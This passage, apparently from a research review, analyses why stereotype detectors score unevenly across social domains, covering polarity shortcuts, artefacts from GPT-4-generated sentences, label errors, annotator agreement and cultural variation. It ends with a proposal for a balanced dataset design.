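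But the filter removed only the bluntest sentences, so most of the difference in tone between stereotypes and neutral sentences remained. For example, it kept "LGBTQ people are abnormal", whose neutral counterpart was "LGBTQ people are unique" because the prompt for neutral versions asked for a "neutral or positive" word in place of the negative one.

The nationality sentences from SeeGULL were built in a similar way. Only offensive phrases were kept, which excluded favourable ones such as "Afghans loyal", and King and colleagues again asked for neutral or positive replacements. ALBERT-V2 also scored higher on these sentences than on the MGSD part, where polarity is more mixed. In both high-scoring additions, polarity is strongly linked to the label. Both also contain sentences written by language models, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of polarity from that of writing style.

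Across all of EMGSD, polarity alone is a weak guide. King and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier trained on tweets and found the following:

| EMGSD label | Positive | Neutral in tone | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | 21.6% | 34.3% | 44.1% |
| Neutral | 34.2% | 44.9% | 20.9% |
| Unrelated | 18.5% | 59.8% | 21.7% |

A program that labeled every negative sentence a stereotype and every other sentence a non-stereotype would have a macro-F1 of about 0.62. That is slightly above GPT-4o-mini's 0.60 but well below the fine-tuned ALBERT-V2's 0.815. ALBERT-V2 must therefore use much more than polarity across the whole dataset. *HEARTS* does not split these figures by domain, so they do not show how much polarity contributes to the LGBTQ+ score.

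### Testing the polarity explanation

The most direct test is to run a sentiment-only baseline in each domain of StereoDetect. Researchers would replace each group's name with "people", so that the name cannot affect the sentiment classifier, and score the tone of every stereotype and anti-stereotype. They would then use the training sentences to choose a cut-off score and measure how often tone alone predicts the label in the test sentences. A second version could learn a separate rule for each group, to account for groups such as mothers and males.

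Errors by the sentiment classifier would make polarity look less useful than it is. If the classifier judges tone correctly with probability s, the baseline's expected accuracy is

measured accuracy = s × A + (1 − s) × (1 − A)

If s = 0.9, accuracy would be 90% in a domain where polarity always matches the label and 58% in one where it matches 60% of the time. Human ratings of how favourable each sentence is would be more reliable, especially for sentences with words such as "rigid", whose tone depends on context.

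This baseline measures only what a detector could gain from polarity. Researchers should compare the detector's accuracy on agreeing and conflicting sentences within each domain to find out what it does gain. If it does much worse on conflicting sentences, it relies on polarity. If it also scores about the same across domains when each has equal numbers of agreeing and conflicting sentences, polarity explains the accuracy gaps between domains.

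There are almost no conflicting sentences about sexual orientation, so researchers would have to write some, such as the favourable stereotype "Gay men are stylish" and the unfavourable anti-stereotype "Gay men are badly dressed". A detector that had learned only to separate praise from disparagement would get both wrong. About 200 conflicting sentences would be enough to distinguish 80% accuracy on them from 90% accuracy on a similar number of agreeing sentences.

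Researchers could run another experiment without writing new sentences. They could train and test a detector on only the agreeing sentences about gender, and compare it with one trained and tested on a random sample of the same size. If polarity makes stereotypes about sexual orientation easy to detect, the first detector should score almost perfectly on gender too. GPT-4o's writing style could not explain that result, because crowdworkers wrote nearly all of the original gender sentences.

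## Clues left by the way sentences were written

A detector can score high on a domain because the domain's stereotypes are easy to recognise, or because whoever wrote the sentences left clues to the labels. If the same people or programs wrote the training and test sentences, those clues work equally well on both, so a high test score is consistent with either explanation. For this reason, *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detectors, criticises the usual practice of setting aside 20% of a single dataset for testing. Both MGSD and EMGSD are split this way.

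Shortcuts also make it harder for a classifier to learn anything else. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that an ordinary classifier uses the shortcut to fit most of its training examples, after which those examples contribute little to further learning. This happens because the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct label's score is −(1 − p), where p is the probability of that label. The slope is 25 times as steep for a sentence at p = 0.5 as for one at p = 0.98. Once a telltale word has brought most sentences to 0.98, the network gets little training signal for learning what people believe about a group, and it tends to memorise the exceptions.

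### How GPT-4 rewrote the stereotypes

The LGBTQ+ part of EMGSD starts from the 1,088 WinoQueer stereotypes left after filtering. King and colleagues asked GPT-4 for two new versions of each. The neutral version replaced the negative word with a kinder one. For the unrelated version, GPT-4 had to use a random word that made no sense, different each time, so "LGBTQ people are abnormal" became "LGBTQ people are teacups". Both versions kept the group's name.

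According to the main text of *HEARTS*, GPT-4 produced all three versions of each sentence (stereotyped, neutral and unrelated). According to its appendix, GPT-4 was prompted for only the neutral and unrelated versions, and the stereotypes kept their original, human-annotated labels. If the appendix is right, GPT-4 chose a word in every neutral or unrelated sentence but in none of the stereotypes, so authorship predicts the label. In StereoSet, crowdworkers wrote all three versions.

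The nationality part needed an extra step because SeeGULL consists of phrases, not sentences. GPT-4 often refused to turn offensive phrases into sentences, so King and colleagues used another model, Mistral Medium. Four of the ten sample sentences in their prompt are about a terrorist, and four are about a criminal. GPT-4 then wrote the other two versions of each sentence. A Yemeni terrorist caught with explosives at the airport became a traveller detained with "materials" in one version and a florist caught with marshmallows in the other. A classifier can label many such sentences correctly by learning to associate "terrorist" with one label and "marshmallows" with another.

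King and colleagues had worried that a detector might learn to flag any mention of a marginalised group. Keeping the group's name in all three versions prevents this, because the name then doesn't help predict the label. But the trait word then carries nearly all the information, so a detector can do well without using the name.

### What word counts can do on their own

*HEARTS* includes a baseline that cannot understand sentences. It turns each sentence into a list of word weights called TF-IDF, which in its basic form is

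weight of word w = (times w occurs in the sentence) × ln(N / n_w)

where N is the number of sentences and n_w the number that contain w, so rare words count for more. Logistic regression then learns how strongly each word points to a stereotype and adds up the evidence. It ignores word order and cannot combine a group with a trait.

King and colleagues trained this baseline and several neural networks on each part of EMGSD and tested them on every part. These are the macro-F1 scores for the baseline, for ALBERT-V2 and for GPT-4o, which they only prompted:

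| Detector | Training data | MGSD part | LGBTQ+ part | Nationality part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | MGSD | 0.657 | 0.532 | 0.673 |
| Word counts | LGBTQ+ | 0.498 | 0.956 | 0.597 |
| Word counts | Nationality | 0.574 | 0.567 | 0.820 |
| Word counts | All of EMGSD | 0.658 | 0.831 | 0.762 |
| ALBERT-V2 | MGSD | 0.797 | 0.747 | 0.759 |
| ALBERT-V2 | LGBTQ+ | 0.600 | 0.973 | 0.707 |
| ALBERT-V2 | Nationality | 0.631 | 0.668 | 0.884 |
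| ALBERT-V2 | All of EMGSD | 0.802 | 0.974 | 0.873 |
| GPT-4o | None of these | 0.656 | 0.475 | 0.666 |

A classifier that only counts words scores 0.956 on the LGBTQ+ sentences, and ALBERT-V2 trained on the same data scores less than two points higher. On MGSD, the word-count classifier scores only 0.657, despite having about 16 times as many training sentences. This 30-point gap arises without any knowledge of social groups. The classifier is additive, so it fails when groups are stereotyped as having opposite traits. It makes few errors on the LGBTQ+ sentences, so they contain few such conflicts.

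The word weights are useless elsewhere. Trained on the LGBTQ+ part, the baseline scores 0.498 on MGSD, about what random guessing would give, and in the other direction it manages 0.532. Training on everything lowers its LGBTQ+ score from 0.956 to 0.831, as one would expect if the same words point to different labels in different parts. (King and colleagues also used a penalty that favours fewer words in the combined run, which may account for some of the drop.)

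ALBERT-V2 transfers more of what it learns. When trained only on MGSD, it scores well above chance on the LGBTQ+ sentences, so some of what it learned is general. Adding the LGBTQ+ sentences to its training data raises the score by another 23 points, a gain that depends on having seen sentences made in the same way.

For GPT-4o, the order of difficulty is reversed. Counting favourable generalisations as stereotypes cannot be the whole explanation. In a test set with 100 sentences per label, a model that flagged every stereotype and every neutral sentence but none of the nonsense would have an F1 of 200/300 for both stereotypes and non-stereotypes, giving a macro-F1 of 0.67. If it also flagged about half of the nonsense, its score would fall to about 0.475, which is GPT-4o's score. Missing nearly all of the stereotypes would produce a similar score, and *HEARTS* does not report which kind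 of error GPT-4o made.

### Nonsense as a clue

By the same arithmetic, a program that spots nonsense and calls everything else a stereotype would get a macro-F1 of 0.67. ALBERT-V2 does no better on EMGSD's gender sentences, where it scores 0.654. The detector may not work the way that program does, but its score does not rule that out.

Detectors can learn to spot nonsense sentences. Shejole and Bhattacharyya regrouped MGSD's test sentences into unrelated ones and all others, and Wu and colleagues' detector had an F1 of 0.977 on the unrelated ones. Shejole and Bhattacharyya's own detector scored 0.608, having trained on StereoDetect and so never seen sentences like "He is a magazine". Detectors trained and tested on MGSD or EMGSD learn to recognise nonsense and score higher for doing so, but this skill is of little use on real text. Developers who report two-label scores should therefore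 also report how well the detector separates stereotypes from anti-stereotypes with the unrelated sentences removed.

Training on nonsense may also lead a detector to label any sensible, familiar statement a stereotype, because the non-stereotypes in MGSD are mostly either absurd or contrary to expectation. Shejole and Bhattacharyya tested the older detectors on seven short sentences. The detectors trained on MGSD and EMGSD both labelled "Humans eat food" and "Not all Muslims are violent" as stereotypes, and the MGSD one also labelled "Hello, my dog is cute" as a gender stereotype. The test used only seven chosen sentences, so it can't show how often this happens.

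### Is it the wording, the tone or the labels?

The *HEARTS* table contains a more telling comparison than the one with GPT-4o. Nearly half of MGSD is about nationalities. If detectors learned mainly about the subject, one trained on the nationality part should do better on MGSD than on LGBTQ+ sentences. The opposite happened with all three neural networks:

| Trained on the nationality part | Score on MGSD | Score on LGBTQ+ |
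|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-V2 | 0.631 | 0.668 |
| DistilBERT | 0.627 | 0.821 |
| BERT | 0.610 | 0.786 |

DistilBERT and BERT did better on the LGBTQ+ sentences after training on about 1,660 sentences about nationality than after training on roughly 41,000 from MGSD. Detectors trained on the LGBTQ+ sentences scored 11 to 13 points higher on nationality than on MGSD. The LGBTQ+ and nationality additions were constructed in the same way, although they cover different subjects.

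But that method also tied polarity to the label in both parts, so a detector that had learned only polarity would transfer between them just as well. One result in *HEARTS* hints that something more general than individual words is involved. Logistic regression on pretrained word vectors, which place words of similar meaning close together, scored 0.633 on the LGBTQ+ part after training on MGSD, ten points more than the version that used word counts.

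However, one result suggests that the LGBTQ+ sentences may be somewhat easier to classify even without training on their style. A detector of slanted wording that had trained on none of these datasets scored 0.597 on the LGBTQ+ part and 0.531 on MGSD, though neither score is good.

Repetition is another possible clue. King and colleagues removed near-duplicates from WinoQueer, but they do not mention keeping related sentences together when splitting the data into training and test sets. Shejole and Bhattacharyya found 272 stereotypes in WinoQueer, and 1,088 is four times 272. That may be a coincidence, or EMGSD may contain each stereotype in four phrasings. If so, a random split would leave at least one other phrasing of a test stereotype in the training data 99% of the time (1 − 0.2³). The baseline could then score high by memorizing the traits in its training data. Anyone with the dataset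 can check this by sorting the sentences by trait.

### Moving to another dataset

A detector that has learned shortcuts should score lower on sentences from a different source. Scores have fallen in every such test, but differences in the labels account for part of each drop.

| Training data | Test data | Macro-F1 | Detector trained on the test data's own source |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | 0.184 | 0.568 |
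| CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | 0.165 | 0.744 |
| MGSD | StereoDetect | 0.444 | 0.946 |
| EMGSD | StereoDetect | 0.629 | 0.946 |
| EMGSD | Web text | 0.557 | None |

The scores for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs come from Wu and colleagues, who fine-tuned ALBERT-V2 on each. The scores look very poor, but the detector trained on StereoSet and tested on CrowS-Pairs still classified 59.9% of sentences correctly. That accuracy is compatible with a macro-F1 of 0.184 only if the average covers at least five labels. It most likely covers MGSD's nine, which would mean that the detector also had to name the domain, and that every label it used that CrowS-Pairs lacks, such as "unrelated", counted as zero. (The 0.568 may also be an average over several labels.) The detector trained on CrowS-Pairs and tested on StereoSet had no unrelated sentences in its training data, but they make up a third of StereoSet.

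A detector trained on both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs did far better on CrowS-Pairs than one trained only on StereoSet. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that detectors trained on the combined data generalise better. It could equally mean that the detector learned the writing patterns of both datasets, since its test sentences came from the same two sources as its training sentences.

Changed definitions are probably not the only cause of the drop on StereoDetect. Its test set has 376 stereotypes and 372 statements of bias against individuals, which usually count as stereotypes under EMGSD's labels if they fit a common belief. A detector that applied those labels perfectly would score 0.87 on StereoDetect if half of the bias statements fit a common belief, and 0.76 if all did. The EMGSD detector scored 0.629, well below both. The MGSD detector's 0.444 may be an average over a different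 number of labels, so the two detectors' scores can't be compared fairly.

Shejole and Bhattacharyya also tested their own detector on EMGSD, counting its "bias" answers as stereotypes. It reached an F1 of 0.818, against 0.805 for the detector trained on EMGSD. They evaluated only the stereotype class. If that means they left out the other sentences, false alarms did not count, and a program that flagged every sentence would have scored 1. Most of EMGSD comes from StereoSet, which StereoDetect also draws on, so most of the test sentences did not come from a new source.

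### Real web text

*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) compared the *HEARTS* detector with three alternatives on two small samples. One had 237 sentences from StereoSet. The other had 134 human-labelled sentences from news, Wikipedia and other web pages.

| Detector | StereoSet sample | Web sample |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-V2 trained on EMGSD | 0.914 | 0.557 |
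| Qwen-2.5-7B, prompted step by step | 0.919 | 0.656 |
| Perspective API, identity attacks | 0.773 | 0.636 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.607 | 0.538 |

The score of 0.914 overstates how well ALBERT-V2 detects stereotypes. Görge and colleagues left out anti-stereotypes, so the non-stereotypes in the StereoSet sample must be mostly unrelated sentences. ALBERT-V2 had also been trained on StereoSet, possibly on the same examples.

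The accuracy, precision, recall and macro-F1 (0.557) that Görge and colleagues report for the web sample all fit a single set of counts. In that set, ALBERT-V2 found 23 of 30 stereotypes and wrongly flagged 49 of 104 other sentences. Most of its errors were false alarms on ordinary sentences, as one would expect from a detector that had rarely seen such sentences labeled "non-stereotype".

Shortcuts explain only part of the fall, however, because the web sentences are also harder. Qwen, a general-purpose model that Görge and colleagues did not fine-tune for this step, lost 26 points, while ALBERT-V2 lost 36. By the same reconstruction, Qwen wrongly flagged 38 of the 104. The sample is unrepresentative because stereotypes are rare in such text, so Görge and colleagues selected sentences by how much the detectors agreed with each other.

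None of these transfer tests gives scores by domain. They show that a detector's score depends heavily on where the sentences come from, but they don't show whether detectors would still score lower on gender than on sexual orientation with new text.

### Checks for shortcuts

Running the TF-IDF baseline on each domain separately would show how much of that domain's score comes from vocabulary, and it takes only minutes on a laptop. *HEARTS* reports the baseline for the three parts of EMGSD but not for gender, profession or religion separately. The labels for this test should not include the domain. Wu and colleagues' baseline reached 0.494 on MGSD's nine labels, which do include it, against 0.739 for ALBERT-V2, but some of the baseline's score came from matching words like "nurse" to "profession".

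Researchers can measure how well traits alone predict the labels by replacing every group name with the same placeholder before training and testing. Masking names only in the test sentences measures how much a trained detector relies on them, although the unfamiliar placeholder may itself cause errors. A high score without names raises the suspicion that the detector is using clues in the wording, but it is not conclusive, because people may hold the same beliefs about every group in a domain.

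Swapping the group in a sentence while keeping the trait shows whether a detector connects the two. "Grandfathers are feeble" fits a stereotype and "Schoolboys are feeble" does not, so the detector should label them differently. For sexual orientation, the WinoQueer sentences that King and colleagues discarded, such as "Straight people are overly sexual", already provide test sentences. A detector that flags these has learned a list of insulting traits.

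**Edit out a suspected clue.** A word can be strongly associated with a label without the detector using it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, test this for classifiers that judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. In their training data, the odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. To find out whether a classifier relies on such a clue, they have a language model remove it with as small an edit as possible, have a second model confirm that the meaning is unchanged, and calculate

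shift = p(label | edited sentence) − p(label | original sentence)

If the average shift is clearly negative, the classifier was using the clue. BERT relied on nine of the ten clues tested, while RoBERTa, a similar model trained on more text, relied on only six, so each detector needs its own check. For EMGSD, one could change "terrorist" to "bomber" and see whether the probability of "stereotype" drops.

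Tools that highlight influential words are a weaker check. *HEARTS* used one called LIME, which hides random words and records how the detector's output changes. LIME ranked the decisive word highest in 64% of the 5,060 test sentences where the dataset marks that word. This shows that the detector often relies on the right word, but not that it compares the trait with the group, since a detector that had memorised a list of traits would also pass this check.

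*When Benchmarks Mislead* recommends testing on a second dataset and checking that sentence length does not drive the result. Length is an unlikely clue in the LGBTQ+ part, where the versions usually differ by a word, but it could be a clue in MGSD, which mixes single sentences with pairs.

The question of whether sexual orientation is easy in itself needs a more specific experiment, because on EMGSD the domain and the writer change together:

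| Domain | Crowdworkers wrote most non-stereotypes | GPT-4 wrote the non-stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.654 | Not tested |
| LGBTQ+ | Not tested | 0.965 |

StereoDetect also used different writers for different domains. GPT-4o wrote its anti-stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people, and crowdworkers supplied most of the material for the other domains.

Separating the effect of the domain from the effect of the writing method would take two more datasets, one of about 1,088 gender stereotypes from StereoSet rewritten by GPT-4 with the WinoQueer prompt, and one of the LGBTQ+ stereotypes rewritten by crowdworkers following StereoSet's instructions. All four datasets should be the same size, and related sentences should be kept together in either the training set or the test set. If the gender score rises to nearly 0.97 on GPT-4's sentences and the LGBTQ+ score falls on the crowdworkers' sentences,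 the writing method explains the high score. If neither score changes, the difference comes from the stereotypes themselves. A further run in which GPT-4 has to keep the tone of the original sentence would show how much of any change comes from polarity and how much from GPT-4's choice of words.

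## Errors and disagreements in the labels

Clues in the wording can make a detector look better than it is, but wrong labels usually make it look worse, because correctly classifying a mislabelled sentence counts as an error. If labels are wrong more often in the gender domain than elsewhere, a detector will score lower on gender even if it classifies sentences equally well in every domain.

### How wrong labels limit a score

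Suppose that a share e of a test set's labels are wrong at random. A perfect detector then has a measured accuracy of 1 − e. For a detector with true accuracy a, the formula is

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The second term covers mistakes that happen to match a wrong label. With a = 0.95 and e = 0.1, the measured accuracy is 0.86.

Label errors also lower F1. If 100 of 300 sentences are really stereotypes and 10% of the labels in each group are flipped, a perfect detector still flags the 100 stereotypes, but only 90 of them are labeled as stereotypes. Another 20 sentences are wrongly labeled as stereotypes. The detector's F1 is 180/210 = 0.86 for stereotypes and 0.92 for non-stereotypes, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.89.

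The same arithmetic also gives the largest share of labels that could be wrong for a given score. On EMGSD, the LGBTQ+ score of 0.965 implies that at most about 3% of that domain's test labels contain random errors. Wrong labels alone would lower a perfect detector's score to 0.654, the gender score, if about 33% of the labels were wrong, and to 0.728, the profession score, if about 26% were. Real detectors also make mistakes, so the true error rates are probably well below these limits.

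A detector can score well in a domain with many bad labels if the errors follow a pattern. For example, if most plain facts about countries are labeled "stereotype", a detector can learn to label them that way in training and be marked correct for it in testing.

### Faults in StereoSet and its descendants

Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues catalogued problems in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021). One StereoSet item that should be about Norwegians is about fish. Tomar, Murthy and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection*, cite this work as their reason for relabelling sentences from both datasets. Shejole and Bhattacharyya added further kinds of fault while building StereoDetect, and found many of them again in MGSD and EMGSD:

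| Domain | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Race, nationality | A belief about a country, not its people | Afghanistan is war-torn (stereotype) |
| Race, nationality | A plain fact | Sierra Leone is in Africa (stereotype) |
| Race, nationality | Two groups at once | A painter from Spain is moody and creative (stereotype) |
| Religion | The wrong meaning of a word | Brahmin is a country in the Middle East, a dish or a handbag brand |
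| Gender | A changed target group | Males like to fish (context), some girls like to fish too (anti-stereotype) |
| Gender | Groups from other domains | A man looks in the mirror (context), some people think Asians are tall (stereotype) |
| Profession | A judgement of one person | "I met a writer who was very boring" (stereotype) |
| Profession | The writer's own taste | Music makes me feel like a dancer (stereotype) |

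A StereoSet worker placed Brahmins, an Indian social class, in the Middle East, perhaps thinking of Bahrain. Such a mistake matters more in religion than in other domains because StereoSet has so few religious target terms. Religion labels also contradict each other across datasets. StereoSet labels a sentence calling the Bible a very violent book as a stereotype, but EMGSD labels a sentence about the Bible's violence as neutral.

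The table lists kinds of fault, but not how common they are in each domain. StereoDetect's size gives a rough idea of how common they are overall. Its 39 target groups from StereoSet should have about 2,050 stereotypes at StereoSet's usual rate, and Shejole and Bhattacharyya kept roughly three quarters of that, about 1,510. Some of the rest may have been duplicates, so the share removed isn't an error rate.

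Correcting a dataset can also introduce errors. In Shejole and Bhattacharyya's table of corrected sentences, a stereotype about gentlemen has become "Commanders are nicest men". The row above it gives "Commanders are friendly" as an anti-stereotype. The error may be only in the paper and not in the published dataset, which anyone can check.

### Anti-stereotypes labelled as neutral

Most of EMGSD's neutral sentences are anti-stereotypes from StereoSet, and some are openly insulting, such as "His grandmother is incredibly stupid". The sentence "She was a very mean stepmother to three kids" also insults one woman in a family role, but it is labelled "stereotype". To separate the two, a detector must have learned that people expect stepmothers to be mean but do not expect grandmothers to be stupid. If the neutral sentences were plain facts, it could just check whether a sentence contains a judgement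 about someone.

This labelling should lower accuracy most for gender and next most for profession, because tone is a poor guide to which sentence is the stereotype in those domains. It should have less effect on nationality, where the more negative sentence is usually the stereotype, and the least on LGBTQ+, where tone is a good guide. The three scores that *HEARTS* reports fit this order.

However, the polarity explanation predicts the same order. StereoDetect labels anti-stereotypes separately, and gender still scores far below sexual orientation there. Merging anti-stereotypes with neutral sentences may widen the gap on EMGSD, but it cannot be the only cause.

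### What agreement figures mean

When several people label the same sentences, Fleiss' kappa compares how often pairs of them agree (P_o) with how often they would agree by chance (P_e):

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Tomar and colleagues had three annotators label 5,012 sentences from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, once for stereotypes and once for bias, and took the majority vote. Kappa was 0.77 for stereotypes and 0.62 for bias. The resulting dataset, StereoBias, covers religion, gender, race, profession and socio-economic status, but the paper does not give kappa for each domain.

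The highest score a detector can reach depends on how annotators' errors are distributed as well as on kappa. Suppose half of the sentences are stereotypes. If every annotator is equally likely to mislabel any sentence, the majority vote corrects most of the errors. If annotators agree on the clear sentences and guess on the rest, which make up a share c of the dataset, kappa is 1 − c, and no detector can match more than half of the guessed labels on average.

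| | Stereotype | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Highest possible accuracy, evenly spread slips | 99% | 97% |
| Highest possible accuracy, guesses on unclear sentences | 89% | 81% |
| Macro-F1 of RoBERTa-large | 0.90 | 0.74 |

All six models that Tomar and colleagues fine-tuned scored 11 to 16 points lower on bias than on stereotypes. Since the sentences and annotators were the same for both, this supports a link between disagreement and low scores. But bias may be harder for both people and models to recognise, so the disagreement may not have caused the low scores.

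Mistakes that all annotators share do not lower kappa. Tomar and colleagues acknowledge that all three of their annotators are Indian, which could have influenced how they judged sentences written mostly by and for Americans. High agreement also doesn't guarantee consistent rules. StereoBias labels three sentences differently even though each describes one person in a way that fits a common belief about a group. A sentence about an Asian medical student whose parents pushed him into medicine is labeled a stereotype, one about a "really dumb and strong" football player is labeled biased but not a stereotype, and one about a Ghanaian friend who is good at sports is labeled neither.

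### Scoring gender stereotypes by degree

An Italian competition included annotators' disagreement in its labels instead of reducing their answers to a majority vote. Comandini, Speranza and colleagues (2026) describe its 1,010 short texts from social media and websites in *GSI:detect at EVALITA 2026*. Four annotators said whether each text contained a gender stereotype, and the text's score is the share who said yes (Greco, La Quatra and colleagues, 2026, *StereoBusters at GSI:detect*).

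| Annotators who said yes | Score | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0 | 302 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 109 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 112 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 130 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 | 357 |

The annotators disagreed on 351 texts (35%), with a kappa of 0.61. A detector that gives one yes-or-no answer per text could therefore match an average annotator on at most 88.5% of the texts, by always giving the majority's answer.

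Annotators split two-to-two on 112 texts. With the same kappa, evenly spread slips would produce about 56 such splits and pure guessing on unclear texts about 147, so some texts really do divide people. However, Comandini and colleagues chose challenging texts, so StereoSet's gender sentences may divide annotators less.

Seven teams took part, submitting 50 sets of scores for this task, according to Comandini and colleagues. The organisers measured the mean squared error (MSE), which penalises a detector less for answering 0.75 than 0 when the true score is 1. They converted it to a scale on which higher is better:

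result = 1 / (1 + MSE / variance of the true scores)

A program that always gives the average score gets 0.5. Without example texts in the prompt, the best team reached 0.70 using GPT-5, and Greco and colleagues came second with 0.63. The two teams' predictions explained about 57% and 41% of the variation in the scores, respectively.

Greco and colleagues also tried to imitate each annotator with a different combination of model and prompt. On the 200 development texts, the best combinations reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 to 0.57 with individual annotators, slightly below the annotators' agreement with each other. Averaging four such imitations worked better than a single model on the development texts but worse on the test texts.

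### Stereotypes differ between cultures

Annotators from different countries may disagree about what counts as a stereotype because different beliefs are common in those countries. SHADES, a 2025 dataset by Mitchell and colleagues, records where people recognise each of 728 statements as a stereotype. In *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026), Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues count 101 recognised stereotypes for the United States, 81 for the Netherlands and 192 for China. For example, "Mexicans are lazy and don't get far" is recognised as a stereotype in the United States but not in the other two countries.

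By these counts, a detector that matched the Chinese labels perfectly would get at least 91 statements wrong when scored against the American labels, and its F1 for stereotypes would be at most 0.69.

Spliethöver and colleagues asked four language models whether statements from SHADES were stereotypes in a named country, giving them a definition and two examples. All four flagged far too many. With an English prompt about the United States, GPT-5.2 (2025), run without its reasoning mode, correctly rejected only 13% of the 627 statements that are not recognised stereotypes there. Its published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 95 of the 101 recognised stereotypes and about 545 other statements. Every statement in SHADES is a stereotype somewhere, so a model cannot reliably answer correctly just by recognising the form of a stereotype.

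All four models gave better results for the United States when prompted in Dutch than in English. Spliethöver and colleagues read some of the explanations and found that those in English were often generic, while those in Dutch took more account of the country. They suggest that safety training, which is probably strongest in English, may make models more likely to flag a statement, but they did not test this directly.

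For *AfriStereo*, Le Beux, Audu and colleagues (2025) ran an open-ended survey in which 107 volunteers from Nigeria, Kenya and Senegal supplied 1,163 stereotypes: 343 about gender, 225 about age, 190 about professions, 184 about ethnic groups, 178 about religion and 43 others. The volunteers were mostly urban, and 68% were Nigerian. Le Beux and colleagues used the results to test which sentences language models prefer, so the dataset does not yet show how well detectors work on African stereotypes.

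Some of the gender stereotypes, such as "women are weak", would be familiar to Americans. Many of the ethnic ones, such as "Yoruba people are loud", would be unfamiliar, and StereoDetect has no Yoruba target group. If this pattern is general, cultural differences should cause more label errors in race and nationality than in gender, so they would be a poor explanation for low gender scores.

### Does disagreement differ between domains?

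In the available figures, annotators seem to agree more where detectors score higher, but they were answering different questions. Kappa was 0.87 for StereoDetect's generated anti-stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people, 0.77 for all of StereoBias's domains together and 0.61 for the Italian gender texts. For the LGBTQ+ sentences, annotators checked whether GPT-4o had reversed a stereotype they could see, which is easier than deciding whether a belief is widespread. Shejole and Bhattacharyya also report a kappa of 0.91 for checking whether generated sentences were neutral, and they kept only the sentences on which all three annotators agreed, which makes the test set easier.

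A fair comparison needs the same annotators to answer the same question in every domain, and similar shares of stereotypes, because the share affects kappa. If each annotator is wrong 10% of the time, kappa is 0.64 when half of the sentences are stereotypes, but only 0.39 when a tenth are. StereoBias already assigns sentences to domains, so its three annotators' separate labels would be enough to calculate kappa and the share of stereotypes for each domain.

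Researchers could test whether label errors cause the gap on EMGSD by having annotators who haven't seen the old labels relabel its roughly 1,260 gender test sentences and as many on profession, then scoring the existing detector against both the old and new labels. If the 7.4-point gap disappears with the new labels, errors in the test labels explain it. If it remains, wrong labels in the training data could still be responsible, and the researchers would have to relabel some of that data and retrain the detector.

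## Designing a dataset and allowing for uneven accuracy

A dataset for comparing domains should vary only the domain. In existing datasets, domains differ in several ways at once. For example, EMGSD's LGBTQ+ sentences come from different writers than its gender sentences, cover fewer groups and have a more predictable tone, so no one can say which difference causes the gap in scores.

### The grid

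The first step is a grid with five fields: domain, target group, trait dimension, polarity and label. Each domain should have the same number of groups, and each group the same number of trait dimensions. These are four rows for gender, with invented examples:

| Target group | Trait dimension | Favourable sentence | Unfavourable sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers | Warmth | Mothers are caring (stereotype) | Mothers are cold (anti-stereotype) |
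| Males | Warmth | Males are gentle (anti-stereotype) | Males are aggressive (stereotype) |
| Schoolboys | Physical ability | Schoolboys are energetic (stereotype) | Schoolboys are frail (anti-stereotype) |
| Grandfathers | Physical ability | Grandfathers are strong (anti-stereotype) | Grandfathers are feeble (stereotype) |

A group's reputation usually lies at one end of a dimension, so most rows can have only one stereotype and one anti-stereotype. Within each domain, designers therefore have to choose as many groups with a favourable reputation as with an unfavourable one. A detector that relies only on tone will then be right half the time.

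Davani and colleagues entered examples from five datasets into their framework and found that vegetarianism, a stereotype about Brahmins, belongs under neither warmth nor competence. The list of dimensions therefore needs a category such as customs for traits like this. Some cells may stay empty because annotators recognise no such stereotype, which could happen with favourable beliefs about some LGBTQ+ groups. Leaving these cells out of the comparison in every domain is better than filling them with invented beliefs.

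A balanced grid does not show how common each kind of sentence is in ordinary text. In *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models*, Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid (2025) point out that the anti-stereotypes in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are artificial and unlikely to occur in normal conversation. The grid is suitable for finding out why accuracy differs between domains, but measuring the detector's error rates in practice also requires a labelled sample of the text it will be used on.

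### Writing and labelling the sentences

The same kind of writer should fill every cell, following the same instructions. Crowdworkers know what people around them believe. A language model is cheaper but has a recognisable style. If a project uses both, each should write half the examples in every cell, and the dataset should record the source of each example. The instructions for anti-stereotypes should ask for a claim that most people in the society would find surprising, and should not mention tone.

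The neutral sentences need to name the same groups as the stereotypes, or a detector can treat any mention of a group as a sign of a stereotype. Shejole and Bhattacharyya used Wikipedia facts and false versions of them written by GPT-4o, which name the groups but are easy to recognise by their style. A sentence citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics on bartenders' earnings reads like an encyclopaedia, unlike "Software developers are nerdy". It would be better if the people who wrote the stereotypes also wrote short factual sentences, such as "Some grandfathers live with their children". A few negated stereotypes, such as "Not all grandfathers are feeble", would test whether the detector uses the whole sentence.

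Every label should come with a record of who gave it, when they gave it and where they live. Existing datasets vary in how much of this information they contain. To describe the people who hold each belief, Davani and colleagues could get both a region and a social group from SeeGULL, but only "US" from CrowS-Pairs. Keeping each annotator's vote also lets later users calculate agreement by domain or produce separate labels for two societies.

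Annotators should see the group's name when they rate polarity. Davani and colleagues give the example of "bossy", which is mildly offensive in general but can be highly offensive when applied to women because it calls their professional behaviour into question.

### Keeping related sentences together

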